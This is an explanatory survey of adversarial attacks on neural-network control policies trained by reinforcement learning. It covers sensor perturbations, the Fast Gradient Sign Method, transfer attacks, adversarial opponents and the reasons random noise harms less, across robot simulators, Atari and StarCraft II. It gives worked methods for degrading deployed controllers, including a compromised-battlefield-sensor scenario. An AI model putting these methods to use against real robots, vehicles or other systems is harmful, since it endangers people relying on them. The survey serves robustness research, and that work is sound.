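# Adversarial attacks on learned control policies: random noise, the Fast Gradient Sign Method and attackers trained by reinforcement learning

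## Control policies, perturbed inputs and what an attacker may change

A control policy is a rule that turns readings from a system into commands for it, such as joint angles into motor torques or a screen image into a joystick move. Engineers now often train neural networks as control policies by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which training favours actions that earn a higher numerical reward. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) lists games, robotics, autonomous driving and energy management among the uses. An adversarial attack on such a policy is a deliberate, usually small change that makes it perform badly. Most research concerns changes to the policy's inputs.

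The idea of adversarial attacks came from image recognition, where tiny changes to the pixels can make a network mislabel a picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied it to networks that play Atari games. Researchers have since focused on how much damage a small change can do, whether an attacker trained by reinforcement learning does more damage than the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), and why random noise of the same size usually does so much less. FGSM computes the change from the network's gradient in one step.

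In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a network to control a simulated one-legged robot, which averaged 3,167 points per run without interference. Random noise in its sensor readings lowered the average to 2,101. A gradient attack of the same size lowered it to 1,410, and a trained attacker lowered it to 636.

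### The control loop

That robot, the hopper, is a standard test problem. Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, the simulator's reference page, describes a two-dimensional figure with a torso, thigh, leg and foot joined by three hinges. At each step the policy receives 11 numbers: the height of the torso, four angles (torso, thigh, leg and foot) and six velocities. It outputs three torques between −1 and 1, one per hinge. The simulator then computes the next 0.008 seconds of motion and returns 11 new numbers and a reward.

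At each step, the hopper receives 1 point for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a very small penalty for large torques. A run, or episode, ends when the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and otherwise after 1,000 steps, which is 8 seconds of simulated time. A hopper that stays up for the whole episode and averages 2 metres per second receives about 3,000 points. If it falls after one second at the same speed, it receives about 375. Standing still for the whole episode would earn 1,000 points, so the score of 636 under the trained attacker almost certainly means the hopper fell.

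The formal name for this loop is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of the next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The return is the total reward in an episode. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted version,

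G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

in which, at γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its face value. Scores under attack are mostly plain sums; Huang and colleagues, for instance, average ten episodes without discounting.

Two further quantities recur. The value V(s) of a state is the expected discounted return from s onwards under a given policy. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

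Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over the possible next states s′.

If the hopper lands leaning forward, a hard push with the foot may add speed on this step but tip the torso past its limit on the next. Such a push has a high immediate reward but a low Q-value, because the hopper loses every later reward. An attacker with good estimates of the Q-values can steer the policy towards such actions.

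### How a network becomes a policy

When actions are discrete, such as the moves of a joystick, the network produces one score per action and, in the simplest case, the program takes the action with the highest score. Changing the input then has no effect unless it gives a different action the highest score. When actions are continuous, such as torques, the network outputs the values themselves, or the centre of a bell curve from which the program draws them, so any shift in the output shifts the commands sent to the motors.

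Five training algorithms come up again and again:

- DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the Q-value of each available action; the policy takes the highest.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains a policy, the actor, together with a critic that estimates V, using many copies in parallel.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) improves a policy from whole episodes and limits how far each update may shift it.
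- PPO (proximal policy optimization) achieves a similar restraint more cheaply by clipping the update. Its critic estimates V, so an attacker finds no ready-made Q-values in it.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a network that outputs one definite continuous action, with a critic that estimates Q-values.

Attack studies generally hold the policy fixed after training. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue that this is realistic because engineers in safety-critical work validate a model and then freeze its weights, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

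### Perturbed observations and the budget

An observation perturbation replaces the true reading s with a false one, ŝ, before it reaches the policy. The policy acts on ŝ while the environment continues from s. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route by GPS. A wrong coordinate does not move the car, but it may cause the policy to steer into a wall.

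A partially observable Markov decision process models imperfect sensors by giving each state a fixed probability for every possible reading. Zhang and colleagues argue that this cannot describe an attacker, who picks the worst reading available. They illustrate their own extension, the state-adversarial Markov decision process, with a three-state example. Without an attacker, the best policy takes action 2 in the first state and action 1 in the other two. An attacker who reports the second state when the system is in the first, and the first when it is in either of the others, makes every action wrong and reduces the total reward to zero. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores its input. The example involves no neural network, so the weakness can lie in the policy itself as well as in the quirks of the network that computes it.

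False readings do harm only by changing actions, and the same paper turns this into a bound. Let D be the largest distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any permitted false reading of it, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Then the greatest loss of value that any attacker can cause is at most

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R_max × D,

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size. The bound is loose. At γ = 0.99 the factor before D is about 19,800 R_max, while two values can never differ by more than 200 R_max, so the formula carries information only when D is about 0.01 or less. It can certify a policy that barely reacts to false readings. For an ordinary network it leaves the damage to experiment.

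An attacker free to invent any reading would make the problem trivial, so researchers require the false reading to lie within a distance ε, called the budget, of the true one. They commonly measure this distance in one of three ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, so every input may move by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can use the whole budget on a few inputs.

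To compare ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks fairly, Huang and colleagues set their limits to ε, ε√d and εd respectively, for an input of d numbers. Their Atari inputs have d = 28,224, with each pixel between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.001, an ℓ∞ attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.001, a difference that rounding removes if the image is stored with the usual 256 grey levels. An ℓ1 attacker may make changes that total about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one frame of Pong, the ℓ1 attack drew a false ball below the real one.

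Budgets from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The software library *RoAd-RL* (2026) applies the ℓ∞ norm to policies with discrete actions and the ℓ2 norm to those with continuous actions. On a robot with 17 inputs, the largest change allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of ε is 4.1 times as long, in straight-line distance, as the largest allowed by an ℓ2 budget of ε. Random noise also differs between papers. Zhang and colleagues add uniform noise to the readings in their 2021 comparison, whereas *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws a random direction and scales it to a fixed ℓ2 length.

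### Actions, forces and opponents

An attacker can interfere with more than sensor readings. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and the policy itself. Rewards matter only during training, so tampering with them has no effect on a policy with fixed weights.

An attack on actions corrupts the command on its way to the motor but leaves the sensor readings correct. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that an attacker could do this through malicious hardware in an actuator or a flaw in the Bluetooth link that carries the control signal. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study one adversary that replaces the policy's action with its own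 with probability α, and another that adds a perturbation to the policy's action. According to *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), small changes to actions can also cause catastrophic failures in robots and vehicles.

An attacker can apply forces directly to the body. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained an adversary to push the hopper's foot in two dimensions while the hopper learned to cope, aiming for a policy that would tolerate unfamiliar friction or mass. Xiao and colleagues also class changes to the road surface or to a robot's weight distribution as attacks on the dynamics. A push changes the true state and everything that follows, whatever the policy decides next, whereas a false reading at a single step has an effect only if it changes how the policy acts.

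An opponent in the same environment can only move its own body and has no access to the victim's inputs or motors. Gleave and colleagues tested this kind of attacker with two simulated humanoids, a runner trying to cross a line and a blocker trying to stop it. A normally trained blocker won 47 per cent of games. A blocker trained solely to beat this one runner won 86 per cent, and it never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions. The researchers then fixed the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of games against the same blocker, although it did worse than before against a normal one. The blocker had therefore been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner observed rather than by physically obstructing it. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games, which rules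 out the explanation that the runner lost merely because its opponent's behaviour was unfamiliar.

### White-box and black-box access

A white-box attacker has the victim's architecture and weights, so it can compute gradients through the network. A black-box attacker lacks the weights. Xiao and colleagues divide black-box attacks by whether the attacker knows the architecture and whether it may query the network by submitting inputs and reading the outputs.

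An attacker who cannot query the victim policy can train a substitute on the same task and compute a perturbation for it, which may also work on the victim. If queries are possible, the attacker can instead train the substitute to imitate the victim, or estimate the gradient by nudging each input value up and down and recording the change. This second method needs two queries per value, which comes to 22 for a hopper observation and 56,448 for an Atari observation. Xiao and colleagues class it as too slow to run in real time, but the delay doesn't matter in a simulator that pauses while the attacker computes.

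An attack's success depends heavily on the attacker's access to the victim. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every attack tested on games was weaker when the attacker could not see the victim's network, and FGSM was much weaker on simulated robots under the same condition. A trained attacker of the kind that Zhang and colleagues built in 2021 needs no gradients from the victim's network, but it must run the victim for many episodes, feed it altered readings and record the reward each time, which few outsiders could do to a working machine.

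### The two test beds

Nearly all the standard measurements come from two families of simulator, Atari games and MuJoCo. In Atari games, the actions are discrete and the network receives the last four screens, each reduced to 84 × 84 grey pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the policy receives far fewer inputs and controls a robot through continuous torques. The table gives the settings and unattacked scores from the 2020 and 2021 papers by Zhang and colleagues, for a DQN policy in Pong and PPO policies in the other environments.

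| Task | Inputs | Budget ε (ℓ∞) | Return without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 28,224 | 1/255 | 21 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 |
| Walker2d (two legs, in a plane) | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner, in a plane) | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 |
| Ant (four legs) | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 5,271 |

In Pong, 1/255 is a single grey level, and 21 is the highest possible score. The robot budgets apply to normalised readings. Normalising usually means dividing each input by its standard deviation, so 0.075 is roughly 7.5 per cent of an input's typical variation, whether the input is a height or a joint speed. Researchers set the budgets by convention for each task, and some are large. For DDPG policies, Zhang and colleagues allowed 0.3 on a balancing pendulum and 1.5, which is not a small change, on Reacher, a robot-arm task.

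## The Fast Gradient Sign Method applied to control policies, 2014 to 2017

FGSM began as an attack on image classifiers. Until 2014, researchers searched for damaging changes to an image with a slow numerical method, and they usually blamed the networks' vulnerability on their extreme non-linearity. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. For a linear function, one line of algebra gives the most damaging small change.

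### From a linear score to a gradient step

Suppose a model multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, which gives the score wᵀx. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the input, the score moves by wᵀη. When no input may move by more than ε, each term wᵢηᵢ is largest if ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The worst change is therefore

η = ε · sign(w),

and it moves the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|), or ε‖w‖₁ for short. The attacker needs only the sign of each weight.

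If the average size of a weight is m, the score moves by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs n even though no single input moves by more than ε. The score moves by 0.825m on the hopper, with 11 inputs and a budget of 0.075, and by about 28m on an Atari screen, with 28,224 inputs and a budget of 0.001. If m is the same for both, the score moves about 34 times as far on the Atari screen as on the hopper, with a budget 75 times smaller.

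Suppose, for example, that a policy with four inputs scores the first of its two actions 0.08 higher than the second, so it takes the first. An attacker with ε = 0.1 tries to shrink this gap by moving every input against the sign of its weight in the gap.

| Input | Weight in the gap | Change to the input | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| 2 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.03 |
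| 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.02 |
| 4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.01 |

The four effects add up to −0.11, so the gap falls from 0.08 to −0.03 and the policy takes the second action. Any budget above 0.08/1.1, or about 0.073, would have changed the action.

A neural network is not linear, but its gradient supplies a linear approximation around any given input. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights θ to lower a cost J(θ, x, y), which measures how far the network's output for input x is from the correct label y. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the same cost. For a small η,

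J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + ηᵀ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y),

so the gradient ∇ₓJ takes the place of w, and the best choice under the approximation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

This method, FGSM, is fast because backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients in training, gives ∇ₓJ in a single backward pass. On handwritten digits with pixels between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25, which leaves the nearly black-and-white digits readable. A shallow classifier then got 99.9 per cent of them wrong. A deeper network got 89.4 per cent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its answers.

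Huang and colleagues accept the linear explanation. A rectified network computes a function made of flat pieces, and they attribute FGSM's success to the large size of those pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this in image classifiers by calculating exactly where the pieces begin and end along the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, and FGSM directions tended to cross them more densely than random directions did. This weakens the case for the assumption behind the derivation but does not change the measured error rates. FGSM can succeed without an accurate linear approximation, as long as most of the signs it computes at the start of the step remain correct further along.

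### The policy's own choice as the label

FGSM needs a label y, and a policy in the middle of a game has none, since nobody has marked the correct joystick move for each frame. Huang and colleagues used the policy's own preferred action as the label, on the assumption that a well-trained policy usually acts well. If a* is the action with the highest probability, the cost becomes

J = −log π(a* | x),

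where π(a* | x) is the probability that the policy gives to a* on input x. Raising J makes the preferred action less likely, hence the name best-action attack. The cost contains no reward, so the attack may replace a good move with one that is nearly as good; gradient attacks that take the consequences into account followed later in 2017.

This works directly for A3C and TRPO, whose networks output probabilities. DQN presented a second difficulty. Its policy takes the action with the highest Q-value with certainty, and a tiny change to the input almost never alters which action that is. The cost is then flat nearly everywhere and its gradient is zero. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that vary smoothly with the input:

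p(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ exp Q(x, b), summed over all available actions b.

They used these probabilities only to compute the perturbation. During play the victim still took the action with the highest Q-value.

With two actions, the cost after the softmax is log(1 + e^(−gap)). This cost rises as the gap shrinks, so each component of its gradient has the opposite sign to the corresponding weight in the gap, and FGSM produces exactly the changes in the table above. With more actions, the gradient is a sum over the alternatives, each weighted by its softmax probability. The attack therefore pushes the policy mostly towards the runners-up, which are the easiest actions to make it choose.

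Other kinds of output require further choices. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) attacked policies that direct troops in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each output specifies whether to attack and the target's horizontal and vertical position. In principle each of these three parts needs its own label, but the researchers found it more efficient to treat all eight output numbers as one list and label the largest, and the attack still worked. Continuous torques do not form a list from which to pick the most probable action, so Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) left the best-action attack out of their robot experiments in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

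Huang and colleagues also derived versions of FGSM for their ℓ2 and ℓ1 limits, ε√d and εd. Under the ℓ2 limit the perturbation follows the gradient itself instead of its signs:

η = ε√d · ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₂.

Under the ℓ1 limit, the attacker ranks the inputs by the size of their gradients and pushes each in turn to its lowest or highest possible value until the changes total εd. In the four-input example, the ℓ2 attack moves the gap by 0.125, while the ℓ1 attack moves it by 0.2 by lowering the first input by the full 0.4, if that input has room to move that far.

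The order of these results follows from the limits. Every perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit is also within the ℓ2 limit, and every one within the ℓ2 limit is also within the ℓ1 limit, so at the same ε the ℓ1 attacker has the most perturbations to choose from.

### Four Atari games and three training algorithms

Huang and colleagues tested the attack on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, they trained five policies per algorithm with DQN, TRPO and A3C, starting from different random weights. They kept the policies that scored within 80 per cent of the maximum, up to three per game and algorithm. Only one policy qualified for some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest. All the networks had two convolutional layers and a layer of 256 units, so architecture can't explain a difference between algorithms.

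FGSM lowered the scores in all four games and for all three algorithms. With the ℓ∞ limit at ε = 0.001, it cut the return by half or more in many cases. The ℓ1 attack lowered scores the most at a given ε, as the sizes of the three limits would suggest. The experiment had no random-noise control, so it does not show how much of the loss came from the direction of the change. Kos and Song (2017) ran that comparison on Pong in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* and found FGSM far more effective than noise.

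The ℓ1 attack also produced the perturbation that was easiest to interpret. In one Pong frame, it drew a false ball below the real one. The DQN policy had been about to make a good move, but with the false ball on the screen it chose another, missed the real ball and lost the point. The network had apparently learned, sensibly, to move towards the ball, and the attack exploited this. The ℓ∞ attack also made a DQN policy miss the ball, but its perturbation was invisible to viewers and has no similar interpretation.

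Later attacks changed even fewer pixels. In *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019), altering a single pixel, about 0.01 per cent of an 84 × 84 frame, lowered the return on Breakout by more than half for policies trained with each of the four algorithms tested. On Qbert, altering two pixels cut a DQN policy's score from 10,000 points to zero.

Policies trained with DQN were the most fragile in the 2017 tests, particularly under the ℓ∞ attack on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the general vulnerability, because it comes from at most three policies per combination and a later result conflicts with it. *Minimalistic Attacks* reports that on Space Invaders, the score of a policy trained with A2C, a synchronous relative of A3C, fell faster than that of a DQN policy.

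How well a policy is trained may affect its robustness as much as the algorithm does. Dabholkar and colleagues found that the attack barely hurt an A3C policy on one of their two StarCraft II maps, even at large perturbation budgets. Without an attack, that policy also scored much lower than its PPO counterpart. They then trained a PPO policy only until it reached a similar score, and it resisted the attack about as well. Each network's output barely changed across most of 10,000 points sampled around one observation, so the perturbation rarely changed the chosen action. A policy that hardly reacts to its input is difficult to mislead, but it also performs poorly. Huang and colleagues discarded their weakest policies, but this does not guarantee that the three algorithms had reached the same standard on every game.

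### Transfer to policies the attacker cannot see

Huang and colleagues also tested two kinds of black-box attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute policy. In transfer across policies, the attacker knows the victim's architecture, training algorithm and settings but not its random starting weights. In transfer across algorithms, the attacker also doesn't know the training algorithm or its settings. They tested every available pairing of substitute policy and victim.

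The attack did the most damage when it was computed with the victim's own weights, less when it was computed on another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least when that policy was trained with a different algorithm. Even across algorithms, it reduced scores significantly in most games, especially with larger perturbation budgets. The ℓ1 version did nearly as much damage across algorithms as with full access in most combinations of game and algorithm. The false ball suggests a reason, since any policy that has learned to play Pong has to react to something that looks like a ball.

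The linear view explains why attacks can transfer between policies. A perturbation can succeed without being the worst one for the victim, as long as it points broadly the same way as the victim's own gradient. Suppose a second policy's gap has the weights (0.3, −0.4, 0.1, 0.2) and stands at 0.05. The perturbation computed for the first policy, (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1), changes this gap by −0.03 − 0.04 − 0.01 + 0.02 = −0.06, which is enough to flip the action. A perturbation computed for the second policy would have changed the gap by −0.10, so the first policy's perturbation, which matches it in three of four signs, achieves 60 per cent of the effect.

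Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, and they tested the idea on images of digits. They computed perturbations for a deep network and showed the altered images to two simpler models, one nearly linear and one built from strongly non-linear units. When the deep network and the nearly linear model both misclassified an image, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 per cent of the time. The figure for the non-linear model was 54.3 per cent. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour accounts for much, but not all, of the transfer between models.

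*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) had reported transfer between two DQN networks shortly before Huang and colleagues did. Its test was easier because the second network had a similar architecture to the first and learned from the same stored experience. Huang and colleagues' policies each gathered their own experience, so policies that played differently saw different screens.

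On simulated robots, transfer between policies is uneven. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) took states that defeated one policy and tried them on other policies trained for the same robot. On the hopper, 98 per cent of the states found against a PPO policy and 97 per cent of those found against a TRPO policy also worked on an A2C policy. Only 13 per cent of the states found against A2C and 23 per cent of those found against TRPO worked on PPO. Transfer was generally lower on the HalfCheetah, whereas the states found against one Ant policy worked on every other Ant policy more than 78 per cent of the time. An attacker with a substitute policy therefore cannot know in advance how well its perturbations will work on the victim.

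### Changes smaller than one grey level

The 2017 attack that halved the return at ε = 0.001 used a perturbation of roughly a quarter of one grey level (1/255, or about 0.0039). If the game's image is stored in ordinary 8-bit form between the attacker and the network, rounding removes the perturbation and the policy plays as usual.

Huang and colleagues point out that the altered images are identical to the originals in 8-bit form, which they offer as a sign of how small the change is. This also limits what the result shows about security. The best-known demonstration of the 2014 image attack did not have this problem, because Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.007 on the network's own input scale, which corresponds to one full step of the 8-bit encoding. They also argued that a classifier has no good reason to react to changes below the precision of its sensor. By that standard, the 2017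 result shows a fault in the network, whether or not anyone could exploit it through a camera or a screen.

To exploit it, an attacker would have to change the decimal numbers that enter the network, after the program has shrunk and rescaled the screen. The attacker would also have to change frames already in memory, because FGSM computes one perturbation for all four input frames together and can do so only once the latest has arrived, when the policy has already stored the other three. Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, conclude that FGSM requires write access to the victim's memory. They argue that an attacker with that much control has no need for subtle perturbations and can simply overwrite the memory. FGSM was fast enough in their test, taking 1.3 milliseconds per step on their computer against a DQN policy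 in Pong, where about 16 milliseconds were available.

The rounding objection applies only to the ℓ∞ attack at very small budgets. The ℓ1 attack at ε = 0.001 turns a few pixels fully black or white, and those changes survive rounding, although a person watching the screen might notice them. Changes made by the ℓ∞ attack at larger budgets also survive. At ε = 0.01, about two and a half grey levels, Tekgul and Marchal found that FGSM cut the scores of DQN policies from 21 to −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score, and from 34 to zero in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Random noise caused no significant drop at budgets up to 0.01. Each result is an average over ten episodes. Raising ε to 0.02 and 0.05 did no further harm, and the Pong scores under FGSM were slightly higher, at −19.9 and −20.5.

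Qiaoben and colleagues ran the one-step best-action attack on other victims, with five episodes per result. They measured the budget in the ℓ2 norm, so ε does not cap the change to any single pixel. If they scaled the budget as Huang and colleagues did, a typical pixel moved by one to four grey levels.

| Game | Victim | ε (ℓ2) | Return without attack | Return under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 0.004 | 20.5 | −20.6 |
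| Pong | A2C | 0.008 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
| Qbert | DQN | 0.007 | 9,402 | 275 |
| Qbert | A2C | 0.006 | 13,564 | 193 |
| Space Invaders | DQN | 0.012 | 509 | 80 |
| Space Invaders | A2C | 0.014 | 634 | 109 |
| BeamRider | DQN | 0.014 | 2,252 | 189 |
| BeamRider | A2C | 0.014 | 15,222 | 280 |

These scores address the point about rounding but not the one about memory. To address the second, Tekgul and Marchal built a different gradient attack. They recorded one episode, used the victim's weights to compute a single pattern that changed its choice on most of the recorded inputs, and added that pattern to every incoming frame. The victim stored the altered frames itself, so the attacker never had to write to its memory. At ε = 0.01, the fixed pattern lowered the DQN policy's score to −19.8 in Pong and from 34 to 4 in Freeway, slightly less damage than FGSM did. Adding the pattern took 0.027 milliseconds.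 The attacker still needs the victim's weights beforehand and a way to alter frames between the screen and the policy.

Dabholkar and colleagues assumed similar access in their StarCraft II tests, which represented a battlefield where an enemy has compromised the sensors. They used Huang and colleagues' method over 100 episodes per setting. Budgets of 0.05 and 0.08 lowered the median reward steeply in most cases, though results at small budgets varied widely between episodes. At ε = 0.1, on the map where the policy has to attack, its troops headed for areas without enemies, and its aircraft, which are crucial to winning there, ended with 2 per cent of their health.

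## Why random noise of the same size usually does little

Comparing FGSM with random noise of the same size shows how much of the damage comes from the direction of the change. On Atari games, noise usually has almost no effect. It does more harm to simulated robots, which have fewer inputs and continuous actions.

### Noise, FGSM and timing in Pong

*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* contains one of the first comparisons of random noise with FGSM. Kos and Song trained an A3C policy on Pong, with each frame reduced to 42 × 42 grey pixels, or 1,764 numbers. Once the policy played as well as possible, they froze it and altered every frame it received. In some runs they added a random value between 0 and β to each pixel. Noise with β up to 0.02 made little difference, but at 0.05 and above the policy played far worse. FGSM succeeded at budgets of 0.001 and 0.005, so the noise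 had to be more than 20 times as large as the smaller FGSM perturbation to do serious harm.

This noise only adds light. At β = 0.05 it brightens the whole screen by 0.025 on average and adds random speckles with a standard deviation of 0.014. This brightening is the same at every pixel and in every frame, so it does not cancel out as the speckles do. The experiment cannot show which of the two disrupted the policy. Noise centred on zero might have been harmless at larger sizes.

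Kos and Song also found that FGSM at ε = 0.001 was a weak attack when it altered only every tenth frame. But computing a perturbation at every tenth frame and reusing it for the nine frames in between did as much damage as computing a new one for every frame. Neighbouring frames in Pong look much alike, so an old perturbation probably still points in a harmful direction.

A third version used the policy's own critic to choose which frames to alter. It altered a frame only if the critic's estimated value V for the unaltered frame exceeded 1.4, which tends to happen when the policy is about to score. This attack altered about 120 of the roughly 1,250 frames in an episode and did much more damage than the blind attack, which altered every tenth frame, or about 125.

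Kos and Song also trained the policy further while adding either noise or FGSM perturbations to its frames. Both kinds of retraining made the policy more resistant to FGSM, even when the perturbations were larger than those used in retraining. Kos and Song called these results preliminary and warned that slower, more thorough attacks might still work.

### Random changes cancel across the inputs

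The linear score from the derivation of FGSM explains most of the gap. FGSM moves that score by ε‖w‖₁ because every input pushes the same way. Now let each change ηᵢ be an independent random number between −ε and ε. Its average is zero and its variance is ε²/3. Variances of independent terms add up, so

Var(wᵀη) = (ε²/3)(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

and the standard deviation of the movement is ε‖w‖₂/√3. The effect of FGSM, measured in standard deviations of the noise's effect, is

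R = √3 · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂.

R is largest, at √(3n), when all the weights have the same size. If the weights follow a bell curve, R is about 80 per cent of that.

| Input | n | Largest possible R | R for bell-curve weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 5.7 | about 5 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah | 17 | 7.1 | about 6 |
| Ant | 111 | 18 | about 15 |
| Pong frame, 42 × 42 | 1,764 | 73 | about 58 |
| Atari, four frames of 84 × 84 | 28,224 | 291 | about 232 |

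The factor √3 arises because FGSM moves every input by the full ε, whereas the root-mean-square change under uniform noise is only ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. Noise that moved every input by exactly ε, up or down at random, would remove this factor but not the rest of the gap.

In the earlier example with four inputs, FGSM lowered a gap of 0.08 by 0.11. If the signs are random, only two of the 16 possible combinations change the action. One is the combination FGSM uses. The other differs from it only in the sign for the weakest input and lowers the gap by 0.09. Uniform noise changes the action even less often, once in 144 draws on average.

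With more inputs, random noise becomes very unlikely to succeed. Suppose FGSM is just strong enough to change the action on the small Pong frame. Random noise of the same size would change it only if its effect were 58 standard deviations from average. The best of 1,000 random perturbations would reach only a little over three standard deviations.

### From linear scores to networks

Networks are not linear, so the argument applies to them only if the boundary between two outputs is nearly flat around the input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how flat it has to be. Let r be the distance from an image to the nearest point where the label changes. If the boundary is flat enough, the distance to a change of label in a random direction is of the order of √d × r, where d is the number of values in the input. For an Atari input, √d is 168.

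Fawzi and colleagues' proof for nonlinear networks covers only boundaries that bend very gently. For a purely random direction and 28,224 inputs, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 140,000 times r. That is hard to check in so many dimensions, so they looked at two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three image networks. The boundaries were close to flat except at points where two of them met.

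They also studied an attacker who picks the best perturbation from combinations of m random directions. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. Across four image networks, the measured lengths were on average within 10 per cent of this prediction, even when m was only a hundredth of d. At that point the attacker needs only 10 times the shortest length, compared with 168 times for pure noise on an Atari-sized input. In one demonstration, they built a perturbation entirely from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

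Fawzi and colleagues measured straight-line distance, whereas most attacks on policies limit the change to each input separately. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the result to uniform noise within an ℓ∞ budget in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*. They found the same ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ as in the derivation above, up to a constant, with the gradient at the nearest boundary point in place of w. If the classifier uses only one input, the ratio is 1, and the random noise needed to change its output is within a constant factor of the smallest adversarial change.

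They tested the formula on 200 photographs with the image network VGG-19, measuring the noise level at which 1.5 per cent of random samples changed the label. The formula predicted this level well. It also predicted how coarsely they could round the pixel values before the label changed, since rounding errors behave much like uniform noise. Most photographs kept their label even at three bits, which gives eight levels instead of the usual 256. Rounding can therefore remove a tiny FGSM perturbation without itself changing the label.

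This also holds when the noise varies across the image, because its effect depends on how well it lines up with the gradient. In another test, Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 photographs, with the same total amount in each. The noise needed to change a label was still mostly between half and twice √d × r, although it was larger for some images with many white pixels.

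All these measurements come from image classifiers. The closest equivalent for a policy is a map that Kos and Song drew from a single Pong frame. One axis followed the FGSM perturbation, the other followed a random direction at right angles to it, and the colour at each point showed the policy's action. The map was a patchwork in which small steps led to different actions, and retraining seemed to break it up further. This fits poorly with a flat boundary. However, an A3C policy picks its actions at random from its probabilities, and the map showed the most common of seven picks. Where two actions were about equally likely, the colour would have varied by chance, so the patchwork may partly reflect a frame in which the policy had no strong preference.

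### Most changes leave the action as it was

When actions are discrete, noise has to close the gap between the scores of the best and second-best actions to change which one the policy takes. If this gap is equally likely at each step to take any value from 0 to 100 standard deviations of the noise's effect, then with R = 58, FGSM changes the action at 58 per cent of steps and noise at 0.4 per cent. Noise does so rarely because it can only change the action where the gap is already tiny.

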